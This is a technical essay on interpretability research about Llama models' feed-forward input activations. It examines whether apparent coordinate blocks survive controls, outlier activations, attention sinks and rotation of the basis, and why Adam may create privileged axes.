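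**Gaussian data with matched covariance** is a harder test. A researcher would simulate a table with the same means, variances and correlations as the real one but no separate kinds of token, then run the same clustering, assignment and pruning on it. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (Kimes, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes SigClust, an established test that follows this logic. SigClust splits the data into two clusters and divides the squared spread within the clusters by the total squared spread. It then compares this ratio with those from hundreds or thousands of data sets simulated from a single Gaussian. An unusually small ratio suggests that the data contain more than one cluster.

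SigClust tests whether the data follow a single Gaussian, so heavy tails alone could make them fail. The same objection would apply to Llama. One remedy is to replace each coordinate's simulated values with its real values, matched by rank, which reproduces the heavy tails and roughly preserves the correlations. Estimating the correlations between 4,096 coordinates well would also take many more than 4,096 tokens. The distillation experiment in the section on sparse latent features uses matched Gaussian data for a related purpose.

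Testing on separate data removes the circularity if the new points are assigned to groups without using the values being tested. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, simulated 100 points of pure noise, found clusters in one part of them, and assigned the remaining points to the nearest clusters. An ordinary test on those remaining points still reported differences between the clusters far too often, because the points had been assigned by the same values that were tested. Similarly, finding the groups of coordinates on one text and then assigning the tokens of a new text to their strongest groups would leave the main selection effect in place.

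A researcher could avoid this problem for Llama because each group has many coordinates. After finding the groups on one text, they could assign each token of another text to a group using a random half of every group's coordinates, and display only the other half. In pure noise, the displayed diagonal would drop from 0.54 to 0.50. If coordinates within each group had a rank correlation of 0.1, it would drop only from 0.67 to 0.66. The split tests whether the groups are more than chance, but it can't distinguish latent features from a smooth chain of correlated coordinates.

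Gao and colleagues instead correct the test. They calculate how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise, counting only data sets that would produce the same clusters. Their basic version assumes independent observations and noise of known size. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) deals with noise whose correlations researchers must estimate, and finds a trade-off between avoiding false alarms and detecting real differences. Tokens in running text aren't independent, so splitting the coordinates is probably more practical here.

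**An untrained model** with the same architecture but random weights, given the same text, may show more structure than one would expect. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders trained on the residual streams of Pythia models, a family of open language models, with sparse autoencoders trained on versions of those models with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each learned direction, which was scored on how well it predicted where the direction was active. In many settings, especially with larger models, the random versions scored about as well as the trained ones.

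The scores fell nearly to chance only when Heap and colleagues gave a token new random numbers each time it appeared, instead of a fixed embedding. The directions from the random versions also tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens. Both results suggest that much of the apparent structure came from repeated words in the text.

Repeated tokens could produce blocks in the same way. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of the tokens and has a fixed random vector. That vector alone creates similarities of about 0.05, positive or negative, between otherwise unrelated coordinates, and these don't shrink as the text gets longer. In 10,000 tokens without repetition, chance similarities would be about 0.01. Clustering would tend to group coordinates that happen to be large for "the", and the assignment would then put every "the" in the same block. An untrained Llama would therefore probably show blocks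 in layer 0.

Such blocks would be real, but training would not have created them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same distinction for probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomly re-initialised copies. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers. In the other layers, much of the information was already in the token embeddings, and the random weights preserved it.

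For Llama, the difference between the trained and untrained models would be more informative than either heatmap alone, particularly in layers 16 and 31. A useful variant would keep Llama's trained embeddings and randomise everything else, as Heap and colleagues did with Pythia. If the blocks in layers 16 and 31 were just as strong in this variant, the trained layers would not be needed to explain them.

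## How do outlier activations change the picture?

Some activations in Llama models are thousands of times larger than a typical one. Sun, Nittala and Burkholz plotted percentile ranks so that such outliers would not dominate their heatmaps, but they grouped the coordinates by the activations' actual values, so outliers could have shaped the groups. The influence they could have had depends on the kind of outlier, because one kind is absent from the layer where the blocks are clearest.

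### Two kinds of outlier

An outlier channel is a coordinate that is very large on many tokens, whereas a massive activation is an extreme value in one coordinate on one token. Sun, Chen and colleagues drew this distinction while studying the residual stream in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They counted an activation as massive if its size exceeded 100 and was at least about 1,000 times the median.

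A middle layer of Llama-2-7B had at most four massive activations among the roughly 40,000 activations for a short sentence. Typical sizes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, against a median of 0.2. They always occurred in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Llama-2-13B had them only on the first token, in coordinates 2100 and 4743. In Llama-2-70B they exceeded 15,000 and also appeared on commas and on words such as "and" and "of". *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that activations in Google's Gemma-3 exceeded 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format.

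Sun, Chen and colleagues counted outlier channels using the definition from Dettmers and colleagues' *LLM.int8()* (2022). A coordinate qualifies if its size exceeds 6 in more than 25% of layers and on more than 6% of tokens. They found 10 such coordinates in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B, and none held massive activations. But outlier channels and massive activations can overlap in other models. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a coordinate in Qwen3-235B that was large on most tokens and exceeded 1,000 on the first.

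All these numbers describe the residual stream. The block analysis uses input activations, which the model has already normalised and multiplied by the learned gain. This gain can make an outlier channel much smaller. In one model that Qiu and colleagues trained, most gains were close to 1, but the gain on the outlier channel was as low as 0.004. At that gain, a value 50 times the root mean square would enter the feed-forward layer as 0.2. They did not report gains for Llama 2 or Llama 3.1, so we don't know whether the ten channels in Llama-2-7B are still large when they reach the feed-forward layers.

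### Which outliers are present at layers 0, 16 and 31?

How massive activations bear on block structure depends on where the model creates and removes them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or two early feed-forward layers write them into the residual stream, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding nearly equal values of opposite sign. In Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward layer in block 1 creates them and the one in block 30 removes them. In Llama-3-8B, they last until the feed-forward layer in block 31, the final block.

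There seem to be no published measurements for Llama-3.1-8B itself, but Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, located the start at layer 1 in a model that DeepSeek made by training Llama-3.1-8B further. Combining this with the result for Llama-3-8B gives the following picture.

| Input activations at | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
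| Layer 0 | Not yet present | Probably not yet present |
| Layer 16 | Present | Probably present |
| Layer 31 | Already removed | Probably still present |

Massive activations therefore can't explain the blocks at layer 0, which are the clearest ones. This assumes that the main heatmap shows layer 0, not layer 2. The outliers that Sun, Nittala and Burkholz mention in connection with that heatmap must be another kind, perhaps outlier channels. Dettmers and colleagues pool all layers in their definition, so it doesn't show whether a channel is an outlier at layer 0.

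### Why massive activations arise

Massive activations are closely linked to attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of the attention from other tokens regardless of its meaning. Mao and colleagues found that the first token received 89% of all attention in layer 2 of Llama-3.2-1B.

The best-supported explanation comes from Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who traced the process step by step:

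1. The first token can attend only to itself. The attention block therefore applies the same linear transformation to it in every text, which pushes its vector towards one particular direction.
2. An early feed-forward layer responds very strongly to that direction. Its gate and up branches both grow with the input, and the layer multiplies them, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the output. Large weights in the down matrix concentrate this output in a few coordinates.
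3. The residual stream carries the result through the middle layers, whose own contributions to those coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller.
4. Normalisation turns each affected token into nearly the same vector. Attention heads can learn to attend to this vector by default.

The first token's meaning hardly matters, since 31,887 of Llama-2-7B's 32,000 vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed in first position. Full stops and line breaks can develop them in a similar way, because in the early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

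To find out what massive activations and attention sinks depend on, Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, generally on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or training at a time. The table gives some of their results. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and the sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

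| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Learned gate on each attention channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Extra normalisation almost eliminated the extreme values but left the sinks in place, while training only on later positions did the opposite. Each can therefore occur without the other, and a model can predict text equally well without either. This is stronger evidence than a correlation in finished models, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and retrained.

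Mao and colleagues dispute part of the mechanism. The derivation of step 2 assumes that SiLU leaves the gate values of affected tokens almost unchanged, but only one of the six models they tested, Llama-2-7B, came close to meeting this condition. They argue instead that a single input coordinate triggers massive activations, number 310 in Llama-2-7B and number 894 in Llama-3.2-1B. In Llama-3.2-1B, this coordinate had a value of 8.8 on the first token of one random sequence, while every other coordinate of that token was below 2 in magnitude. When they fed the layer random vectors, the output had massive activations if the largest value was in coordinate 894, but none if it was in coordinate 0 or 1742.

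A further experiment gives their account less support. They overwrote coordinate 894 on the first token of ten sentences and measured the attention sink in the next layer. The token's share of attention fell from 0.89 to about 0.46, but only when the new value was −7.5 or lower. Values above −2.5, including zero, left the sink intact. The token's other coordinates must therefore be able to sustain the sink without a large value in coordinate 894. This fits a trigger direction spread over several coordinates better than a single switch.

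Other accounts address why sinks form at all. Softmax makes attention weights sum to one, so a head can't attend to nothing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that this forces a sink in one artificial task, where the model must combine information from the context at a trigger token and output zero otherwise. ReLU attention doesn't have this constraint and can solve the task without a sink. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) attributes sinks and massive activations to training, which tends to concentrate softmax outputs on a few entries. Both accounts are compatible with the mechanism in Llama, but neither explains where in the network the extreme values appear.

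Outlier channels seem to have a different origin from massive activations. Qiu and colleagues found no massive activations in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, which have learned sinks built into their attention, but the outlier channels remained. They argue that these channels let the model control the size of the whole vector, because a large value in one coordinate raises the root mean square and so makes all the token's other coordinates smaller after normalisation.

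### Normalisation and thresholds

When a token has massive activations, the same rescaling makes its other values much smaller. The first token in Llama-2-7B has values of 2,622 and 1,547 in its two extreme coordinates, which alone give it a root mean square of about 47.6. Normalisation turns them into about 55 and 33, and turns a typical value of 0.2 into 0.004. An ordinary token has a root mean square of around 0.4, judging by the percentiles that Sun, Chen and colleagues report, so the same 0.2 would become 0.5.

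The other two massive activations, 802 and 477, have almost the same ratio and presumably belong to the full stop or line break. They also become 55 and 33, so two different tokens enter the next block as almost the same vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed this by measuring cosine similarities close to 1 between affected tokens.

The learned gain is the same for every token, so it can't undo the shrinkage, and each remaining coordinate is still about 120 times smaller than it would be on an ordinary token. TEAL then applies a single threshold, and even at 40% sparsity, a coordinate would need to be about 60 times its usual size to survive on such a token. Pruning should therefore zero all but one or two entries in the token's row. This follows from arithmetic, and nobody seems to have published the per-token counts of surviving activations that would confirm it.

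Pruning instead keeps most of the values in an outlier channel that is still large after the gain. A channel that varies ten times as much as the other coordinates would lose only about 8% of its values at 70% sparsity. Its column would be nearly full, so it would carry almost no information about which tokens belong together.

Outlier tokens and outlier coordinates don't move the threshold much, because each group makes up only 0.2% of the values (two of every 1,024 tokens and ten of 4,096 coordinates).

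An outlier channel can also affect the rest of the table. Suppose it accounts for half of the squared length of some tokens and almost none of the squared length of others. After normalisation, the other coordinates are about 0.71 times as large on the first group of tokens as on the second. A threshold that keeps 30% of values on the second group then keeps only 14% on the first. The pruned table would have dense and sparse rows, and the sizes of the other coordinates would rise and fall together across tokens, but the coordinates would not form groups. Deleting the outlier's column after normalisation would not remove this pattern, because the other values have already been rescaled.

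### Similarity between coordinates

A single token can make two unrelated coordinates look almost identical, as in this invented example.

| Token | Coordinate *a* | Coordinate *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

Over the first four tokens, the products of *a* and *b* are 1, −1, −1 and 1. They add up to zero, so the cosine similarity is zero. The fifth token adds 100 to the sum of products and raises each column's sum of squares from 4 to 104, so the similarity becomes 100/104, or 0.96.

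More data dilutes the effect slowly. Suppose two coordinates are unrelated on 1,000 ordinary tokens, with a mean square of 1, and have the values 55 and 33 on one further token. Their similarity over all 1,001 tokens is about 0.63. In Llama-2-7B the two massive activations have opposite signs, so the similarity would be about −0.63. Whether the clustering groups these coordinates depends on how it handles negative similarities, which is unreported.

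However, normalisation limits how many coordinates a token can affect in this way. Before the gain is applied, the squares of a token's 4,096 values always add up to 4,096. The gain only rescales whole columns, so it doesn't change cosine similarities. For one token among 1,000 to create a similarity of 0.1 between otherwise unrelated coordinates, its squared value in each must be about 111, which is possible in at most about 37 coordinates. When a token has a massive activation, two coordinates account for almost all of the total.

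Massive activations therefore probably don't cause the 20 blocks, even at layer 16. They can link two coordinates and distort one or two rows in each 1,024-token passage, but they can't explain why the other 4,094 coordinates form groups.

Outlier channels are a more serious problem, because cosine similarity doesn't subtract each coordinate's average. Suppose two coordinates vary independently, each with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Their cosine similarity is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, although their correlation is zero. Clustering would probably put them in the same group. The same could happen to any coordinates whose averages are far from zero compared with their spread, even if their values are small.

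When an analysis compares tokens instead of coordinates, a few coordinates can dominate the result. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) called these "rogue dimensions". Sun, Chen and colleagues report that the pair found some in GPT-2 with values of up to 3,000, and that these largely determined several standard measures of similarity. If one coordinate holds half of the squared length of each of two tokens' vectors, with the same sign, the tokens' cosine similarity is 0.5 even if their other coordinates add nothing to it. The Llama analysis avoids this problem because it uses cosine similarity to group only coordinates, but a method that also clustered tokens would face it.

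### What percentile ranks protect, and what they don't

Using ranks prevents any single cell from washing out the heatmap's colours, since a value of 2,622 gets a rank of 1 and the next largest value gets a rank just below it. Ranks also limit how much any one extreme value can affect the assignment of tokens to groups. In a group of 205 coordinates, changing one rank from 0 to 1 moves the average rank by only 0.005.

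Ten outlier channels together can still have a large effect. Suppose they all fall into one of the 20 groups, their values always rank near the top for their token, and everything else is noise. They would raise that group's average rank by about 0.024, while chance alone makes the group averages vary by only about 0.020. The group would get about 29% of all tokens instead of 5%, and the heatmap would show one large block. Ranking values within each coordinate would avoid this.

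Ranking also discards the size of the values. A group whose values are barely above the rest can get the same average rank as one whose values are fifty times larger, so a bright block needn't contain much of the activations' total strength. In an emptied row, almost all the values are zeros with the same rank. The assignment then depends on the one or two values that survive, or on the software's rule for ties if none do.

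The main weakness is that ranking happens only after clustering. If outliers have already distorted the groups, ranking can't repair them, and it can make the distortion harder to notice because the extreme values no longer stand out in the picture.

### Better ways to handle outliers

Another option is to deal with outliers before clustering. The table below compares four ways to do this on the two idealised cases above. The true relationship is zero in both, and chance would shift the measured value by about 0.03 in either direction.

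| Treatment | Similarity with one shared huge token | Similarity of two steady outlier channels |
|---|---|---|
| None (cosine similarity) | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Drop the huge token | 0 | 0.90 |
| Standardise each coordinate | 0.63 | 0 |
| Clip all values at ±3 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Rank correlation | 0.003 | 0 |

**Dropping tokens** is simple and discards little data, but dropping only the first token isn't enough for Llama-2-7B, which also has massive activations on the first full stop or line break. A safer rule would drop every token that has more than, say, half of its squared length in two coordinates. This rule adapts to the model without a list of special tokens. It should use the values before the gain, because the gain might hide the imbalance.

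**Standardising** means subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the false similarity between steady outlier channels, but not the similarity caused by a token with huge values in both coordinates, because that token still dominates both after rescaling. Standardising before pruning also changes which activations survive. The coordinates then lose more similar shares of their values, but the result no longer shows what TEAL does to the model.

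**Clipping** caps extreme values and leaves the rest unchanged. It nearly eliminates the effect of a single token, but the choice of cap is arbitrary. It also makes the two steady channels look slightly more alike, because it removes some of their independent variation.

**Rank correlation** replaces each coordinate's values with their ranks across tokens before comparing coordinates. It is the only one of the four that handles both cases. It works best on unpruned activations, since at 70% sparsity most ranks would be tied. A small difference between two middling values counts as much as a large difference, so rank correlation could miss coordinates that are related only when they are strongly active, a pattern that latent features might produce.

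A sensible check would therefore be to cluster twice, once with rank correlation and once with cosine similarity after dropping the extreme tokens and standardising, and to trust only groups that appear both times. Rotating the coordinate system also removes outliers, but it replaces the coordinates that make up the blocks.

The choice also affects the control data. A simulation that matches the real covariance would reproduce the similarity of 0.63 as a moderate correlation across all tokens, even though only one token produces it. The simulated table could then have more structure than the ordinary tokens do, and real blocks might fail a comparison they should pass. Researchers should deal with the outliers first and build the controls from what remains.

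### Should an analysis leave out activations that the model needs?

Llama-2-7B depends on its massive activations. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set all four to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity became infinite and average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing four activations of median size made no difference. Liu and colleagues also found that pruning the first tokens of a text does damage, which they attribute to attention sinks.

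But the model works about as well when its massive activations are held constant. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced them with their averages over 100 texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy changed by only 0.01 percentage points. The largest one averaged 2,557 across texts, with a standard deviation of 141. These activations act like constants stored on certain tokens. Block structure is about how tokens differ, and a constant tells us almost nothing about that, so leaving these values out of the table loses very little. It also leaves the model unchanged, unlike setting them to zero while the model runs.

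The case for leaving out outlier channels is weaker. Qiu and colleagues think these channels mainly rescale other coordinates and carry little information about particular inputs. The channels' very small gains support this view, but clipping experiments show that the channels still contribute something. When the researchers trained a model with gated attention, which has few massive activations, and capped every value in its residual stream at 10, training still worked but the final loss was 0.003 higher. In a model with ordinary attention, a cap of 100 or less made training fail.

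Qiu and colleagues also found that replacing normalisation with DynamicTanh raised the final loss substantially, from 1.964 to 2.216. DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so one coordinate can't rescale the others. Sun, Canziani and colleagues, however, saw no drop in performance from the same replacement. The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Qiu's group normally used 0.0043 but had to lower it to 0.0005 for the DynamicTanh model to train stably, while the other group used 0.0003 from the start. How much a model depends on rescaling by outliers is therefore unclear.

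Until someone measures what outlier channels do in Llama's feed-forward inputs, it is better to report the groups both with and without them. Outlier channels are probably the explanation if removing them, about ten coordinates out of 4,096, makes one large block at layer 0 disappear and scatters its tokens over the other groups. If the blocks remain, something else explains them.

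## Do single coordinates of the input carry meaning?

On current evidence, single coordinates of the input activations carry only slightly more meaning than randomly chosen directions. Llama's design doesn't require them to carry any, because one can rotate the model's coordinate system without changing its output for any text, even though the rotation generally destroys coordinate blocks. If the original coordinates are special, training must have made them so.

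### Rotating a model without changing its output

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that this works for any transformer that uses RMSNorm, as Llama does. The proof uses an orthogonal matrix *Q*, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Its transpose Qᵀ reverses the rotation. The argument has four steps:

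1. **Fold in the gain.** Multiply each column of the gate and up matrices by the gain for that coordinate, and do the same for the other matrices that read a normalised vector. Normalisation then only divides by the root mean square.
2. **Rotate what enters the residual stream.** Replace every token embedding *e* with Q · e, and multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by Q, so that down becomes Q · down. Because Q · a + Q · b equals Q · (a + b), the stream *h* becomes Q · h throughout.
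3. **Normalise.** The rotated vector has the same length as the original and therefore the same root mean square. The input activations *x* become Q · x.
4. **Undo the rotation wherever the model reads the stream.** The gate matrix becomes gate · Qᵀ, so the layer computes gate · Qᵀ · Q · x, which is just gate · x.

The hidden activations, the attention weights and the predictions stay the same, apart from rounding errors. Only the coordinates of the residual stream and the input activations change.

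A two-dimensional example shows what happens to blocks. A rotation by 45 degrees turns (a, b) into ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2).

| Token | Original 1 | Original 2 | Rotated 1 | Rotated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| B | −4 | 0 | −2.83 | −2.83 |
| C | 0 | 4 | −2.83 | 2.83 |
| D | 0 | −4 | 2.83 | −2.83 |

The original table has two clean blocks, but in the rotated one every token is equally large on both coordinates. The next layer can't tell the difference. Suppose one row of its gate matrix is (2, 1), which gives 8 for A and 4 for C. The rotated row is (0.71, 2.12), which also gives 8 and 4. (Normalisation would divide all four tokens by the same number, so the example leaves it out.)

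Some rotations do preserve blocks, namely those that mix coordinates only within a block. A random rotation of 4,096 coordinates mixes all of them.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) rotated Llama models to remove outliers, which make it difficult to store weights and activations as 4-bit numbers. Each new coordinate adds or subtracts every old one in equal proportion. The paper's plots of the input activations in the tenth layer of Llama-2-7B show obvious outliers before the rotation and none after it.

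The same kind of rotation would change what pruning does to the first token in Llama-2-7B, whose two extreme coordinates are about 55 and 33 after normalisation. The rotation would spread these two values over all 4,096 coordinates, adding ±0.86 and ±0.52 to each, so every new coordinate would be about 1.4 or 0.3 in size. A threshold set for 70% sparsity would then keep about half of the token's entries instead of one or two. So the effect of pruning depends on the choice of axes, even though the choice doesn't change the unpruned model's output.

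Hidden activations are different because SiLU acts on each entry separately, so rotating before SiLU doesn't give the same result as rotating after it. *QuaRot* therefore needs an extra rotation after the nonlinearity while the model runs, and a modified down matrix reverses it. The layer's computation fixes the hidden coordinates, apart from their order and scale, but not the input coordinates.

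### What is left of the block claim

Two models can thus compute the same function even though only one has blocks in its input coordinates. Whether blocks appear depends partly on the axes that training happened to produce.

A weaker claim is that the tokens fall into groups whose vectors lie near separate subspaces at right angles to one another. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of some directions. Rotating the input would not change whether this claim is true. Coordinate blocks are the special case in which each subspace consists of a few of the original axes. The weaker claim is closer to what Sun, Nittala and Burkholz mean by structure in the "latent feature space", but their heatmaps can show only the special case.

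Rotation could also serve as a control for the heatmaps. One could multiply the table of input activations by a random orthogonal matrix, then repeat the clustering, pruning and plotting. This preserves the distances and angles between tokens, so repeated words stay as similar as before. If the blocks were just as clear after rotation, they would not depend on the original coordinates. If they were less clear, the coordinates would matter, though perhaps only because of outlier channels. Sun, Nittala and Burkholz don't report such a test.

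### Why training might favour some axes

A coordinate system whose axes are special to the network is called a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues tested for one with kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. For a token's coordinates with mean *m*, it is

average of (x_i − m)⁴ / ( average of (x_i − m)² )²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a few very large coordinates can make kurtosis far higher. In a 200-million-parameter model, the residual stream's kurtosis was far above 3 before a random rotation and almost exactly 3 after it, so the original axes were unlike random ones.

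Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the heavy tails. The tails remained when they gave normalisation a single gain for all coordinates, which removed its dependence on the axes. Rounding errors were an unlikely cause too, since rotating the finished model barely changed its loss. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. When all layers shared one rotation, the tails appeared in the layers' coordinates but not in the stream's. When each layer had its own rotation, the tails nearly vanished. Both kinds of model predicted text as well as an ordinary one, so transformers don't need a privileged basis in the residual stream to work well.

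The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the method that adjusts the weights during training. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the coordinates rotates the change in the same way. Adam rescales the change to each weight separately, using that weight's recent gradients, so training depends on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues attributed the effect to Adam only tentatively because they had not trained a model without it.

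Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with SGD until the losses matched, which took SGD about 16 times as many steps. Kurtosis exceeded the bell curve's value by more than 100 with Adam and by about 0 with SGD. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp, a related method, and about 3 with SGD. This comparison alone is less convincing because their SGD model also predicted text worst. But they also built a version of Adam that works in rotated coordinates, and it removed the outliers without hurting performance.

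The effect isn't specific to transformers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports higher kurtosis with Adam than with SGD in a simple image classifier, even though both trained equally fast. Adam's performance also depends on the choice of axes. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameters.

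The evidence that Adam is responsible is therefore strong, at least in small models. But kurtosis mostly reflects a few outlier channels, and it doesn't show that any coordinate has a meaning. Kaul and colleagues suspect that these channels are a by-product of the optimiser and don't correspond to meaningful features, but Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that some learned features align with them.

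### Do the original axes line up with anything meaningful?

The most direct test comes from de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They recorded the residual streams of 12 language models, including two small Llama models, and tested how well single coordinates matched targets outside the model, such as a coordinate of another model. For each target, they picked the most strongly correlated coordinate on one set of sentences and measured the correlation on other sentences. They repeated this after random rotations, and after a rotation optimised to maximise the match.

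Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with random ones. The gap was small, but the original axes scored higher in all 12 comparisons. They also matched brain scans of people reading the same sentences better on average (0.065 against 0.054 in one experiment and 0.071 against 0.052 in another). For linguistic properties such as grammatical correctness and how pleasant a word's meaning is, the original axes again did better on average, by 0.018 to 0.054.

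The optimised rotation did much better than the original axes on the linguistic properties. A single rotation for all the properties reached correlations of about 0.58 to 0.78. The models evidently represent these properties, but mostly along directions other than the coordinate axes.

Training seems to create most of the original axes' small advantage over random ones. In Pythia models, the gap averaged 0.003 before training, which could be chance, and 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that coordinates of the residual stream get some meaning from hidden activations. If a coordinate receives most of its input from a few hidden entries, and those entries respond to particular things, the coordinate will too.

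Given these results, it is possible that blocks carry some meaning, but there is little reason to expect strong ones. A random axis predicted another model's coordinates more than nine tenths as well as an original axis did. The study averaged activations over whole sentences and used the stream before normalisation, so it doesn't directly measure the input activations of single tokens.

### Can the signs of coordinates reveal features?

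*Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla, 2026) makes a much stronger claim for the original axes. It argues that the sign of each coordinate encodes content and its size encodes confidence, so one can read features by counting signs.

The method starts by running every token in the vocabulary through a model on its own and recording the signs in the residual stream at one layer. For a category such as animals, it takes 50 example tokens and scores each coordinate by

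(1 + |p − q|) / 2

where *p* is the share of the examples with a positive sign and *q* is that share in the whole vocabulary. A coordinate that doesn't distinguish the category scores 0.5. The feature consists of all coordinates that score at least 0.75, together with their usual signs in the category. A new token's score is the share of those coordinates on which it has the expected sign.

Across 175 categories and four language models, this score separated members from other tokens with an average AUC of 0.975 to 0.993. AUC is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The best single coordinate for a category averaged 0.77 to 0.84. On one layer of Gemma 3-4B, counting signs reached 0.952, compared with 0.824 for the best single feature of a trained sparse autoencoder and 0.958 for a classifier that combined 20 autoencoder features.

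Nalagatla checked the results against random sets of example tokens, untrained models, permuted signs and shuffled weights. All of these did much worse, so the categories are a product of training. But none of these controls rotates the activations, and a rotation control is needed to show that the original axes are special.

A simple calculation suggests that rotation might not matter much. Suppose a category shifts each of 1,000 independent, bell-shaped coordinates by half a standard deviation, up or down. A member of the category then has the sign that matches the shift on 69% of the coordinates, and a non-member on 50%. After a random rotation, members still match on about 65%. With 1,000 coordinates, these percentages vary by chance by only about 1.6 points, so counting signs would still separate the two groups almost perfectly. A feature spread over many coordinates can therefore be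 read from signs in nearly any coordinate system.

Nalagatla also trained an ordinary linear classifier for each category, which raised the AUC by only 0.018. The classifiers' weights almost always had the signs the counting method would predict, and Nalagatla takes this as evidence that features follow the original axes. But we should expect the same agreement with any choice of axes, as long as the coordinates are only weakly related.

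The interventions suggest that combinations of coordinates carry meaning, rather than single ones. Flipping all of a feature's signs near the model's output made the category's words much less likely, while flipping an equal number of random signs had little effect. Flipping a single coordinate or a small group did nothing, and the effect began at about 200 to 500 coordinates. Flipping that many is a large push against the feature's direction, so we would also expect this result if features were directions.

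Two other findings fit poorly with the idea of separate blocks. The features that Nalagatla found without labels used, on average, between 24% and 55% of a model's coordinates, and in one model features shared about 35% of their coordinates. If a model had 20 separate blocks, each would contain about 5% of the coordinates and share none with the others.

The coordinates' signs were also nearly independent. Mutual information measures how much knowing one sign helps predict another, with a maximum of 1 bit. Among 1,000 random pairs in running text, it never exceeded 0.015 bits in any of the four models, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 for bell-shaped coordinates. If the coordinates formed 20 equal groups, about 50 of those pairs would have both coordinates in the same group, so strong correlations within groups would probably have shown up. Weak ones could have been missed,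 and a correlation of 0.22 within groups would still put the diagonal of a heatmap near 0.6. None of the four models is a Llama model, so this is only indirect evidence about Llama's layer 0.

### What the bell-shaped inputs suggest

Liu and colleagues, who developed TEAL, didn't try to explain why input activations look Gaussian and hidden activations look Laplacian. Features that are spread over many coordinates would account for the Gaussian shape. If *a_f* is the strength of feature *f* on a token, and *v_fi* is the part of its direction that lies along coordinate *i*, then

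x_i = Σ a_f · v_fi

When many features contribute to each coordinate and none dominates, their sum approaches a bell curve, by the central limit theorem. Even a single feature produces a bell curve if its direction is random, because the entries of a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions follow one.

But a bell curve is weak evidence for such features, because adding up many small, meaningless contributions or randomly rotating almost any data would also produce one. Liu and colleagues' histograms pool all the coordinates, so a few percent of unusual ones could easily go unnoticed.

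The shape of the histograms gives some evidence of how strong the blocks can be. Suppose that each token's values are Gaussian, with a larger spread in one of 20 equal groups. If values inside that block are typically 1.5 times as large as the others, the pooled kurtosis is 3.2, and the histogram is hard to tell from a Gaussian by eye. If they are three times as large, the kurtosis is 7.7, higher than a Laplace distribution's 6, and if the values outside the block are exactly zero, it is 60. Liu and colleagues plotted layers 8, 16 and 24 of Llama-3-8B, but not layer 0. Their roughly Gaussian histograms are therefore evidence against strong blocks in those three layers, but not against weak ones.

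The Laplacian shape of the hidden activations' distribution also doesn't prove that hidden coordinates carry meaning. Each hidden activation is a product of two numbers, and the product of two independent zero-mean Gaussian variables already has a sharply peaked distribution with a kurtosis of 9.

### Rotating before pruning

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *La RoSA*, found that pruning works better after a well-chosen rotation of the activations, which suggests that the original axes are not especially suitable for pruning. For each layer, they used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the activations vary along them. They rotated the activations onto those directions, set the smallest entries to zero, and undid the rotation in the next weight matrix.

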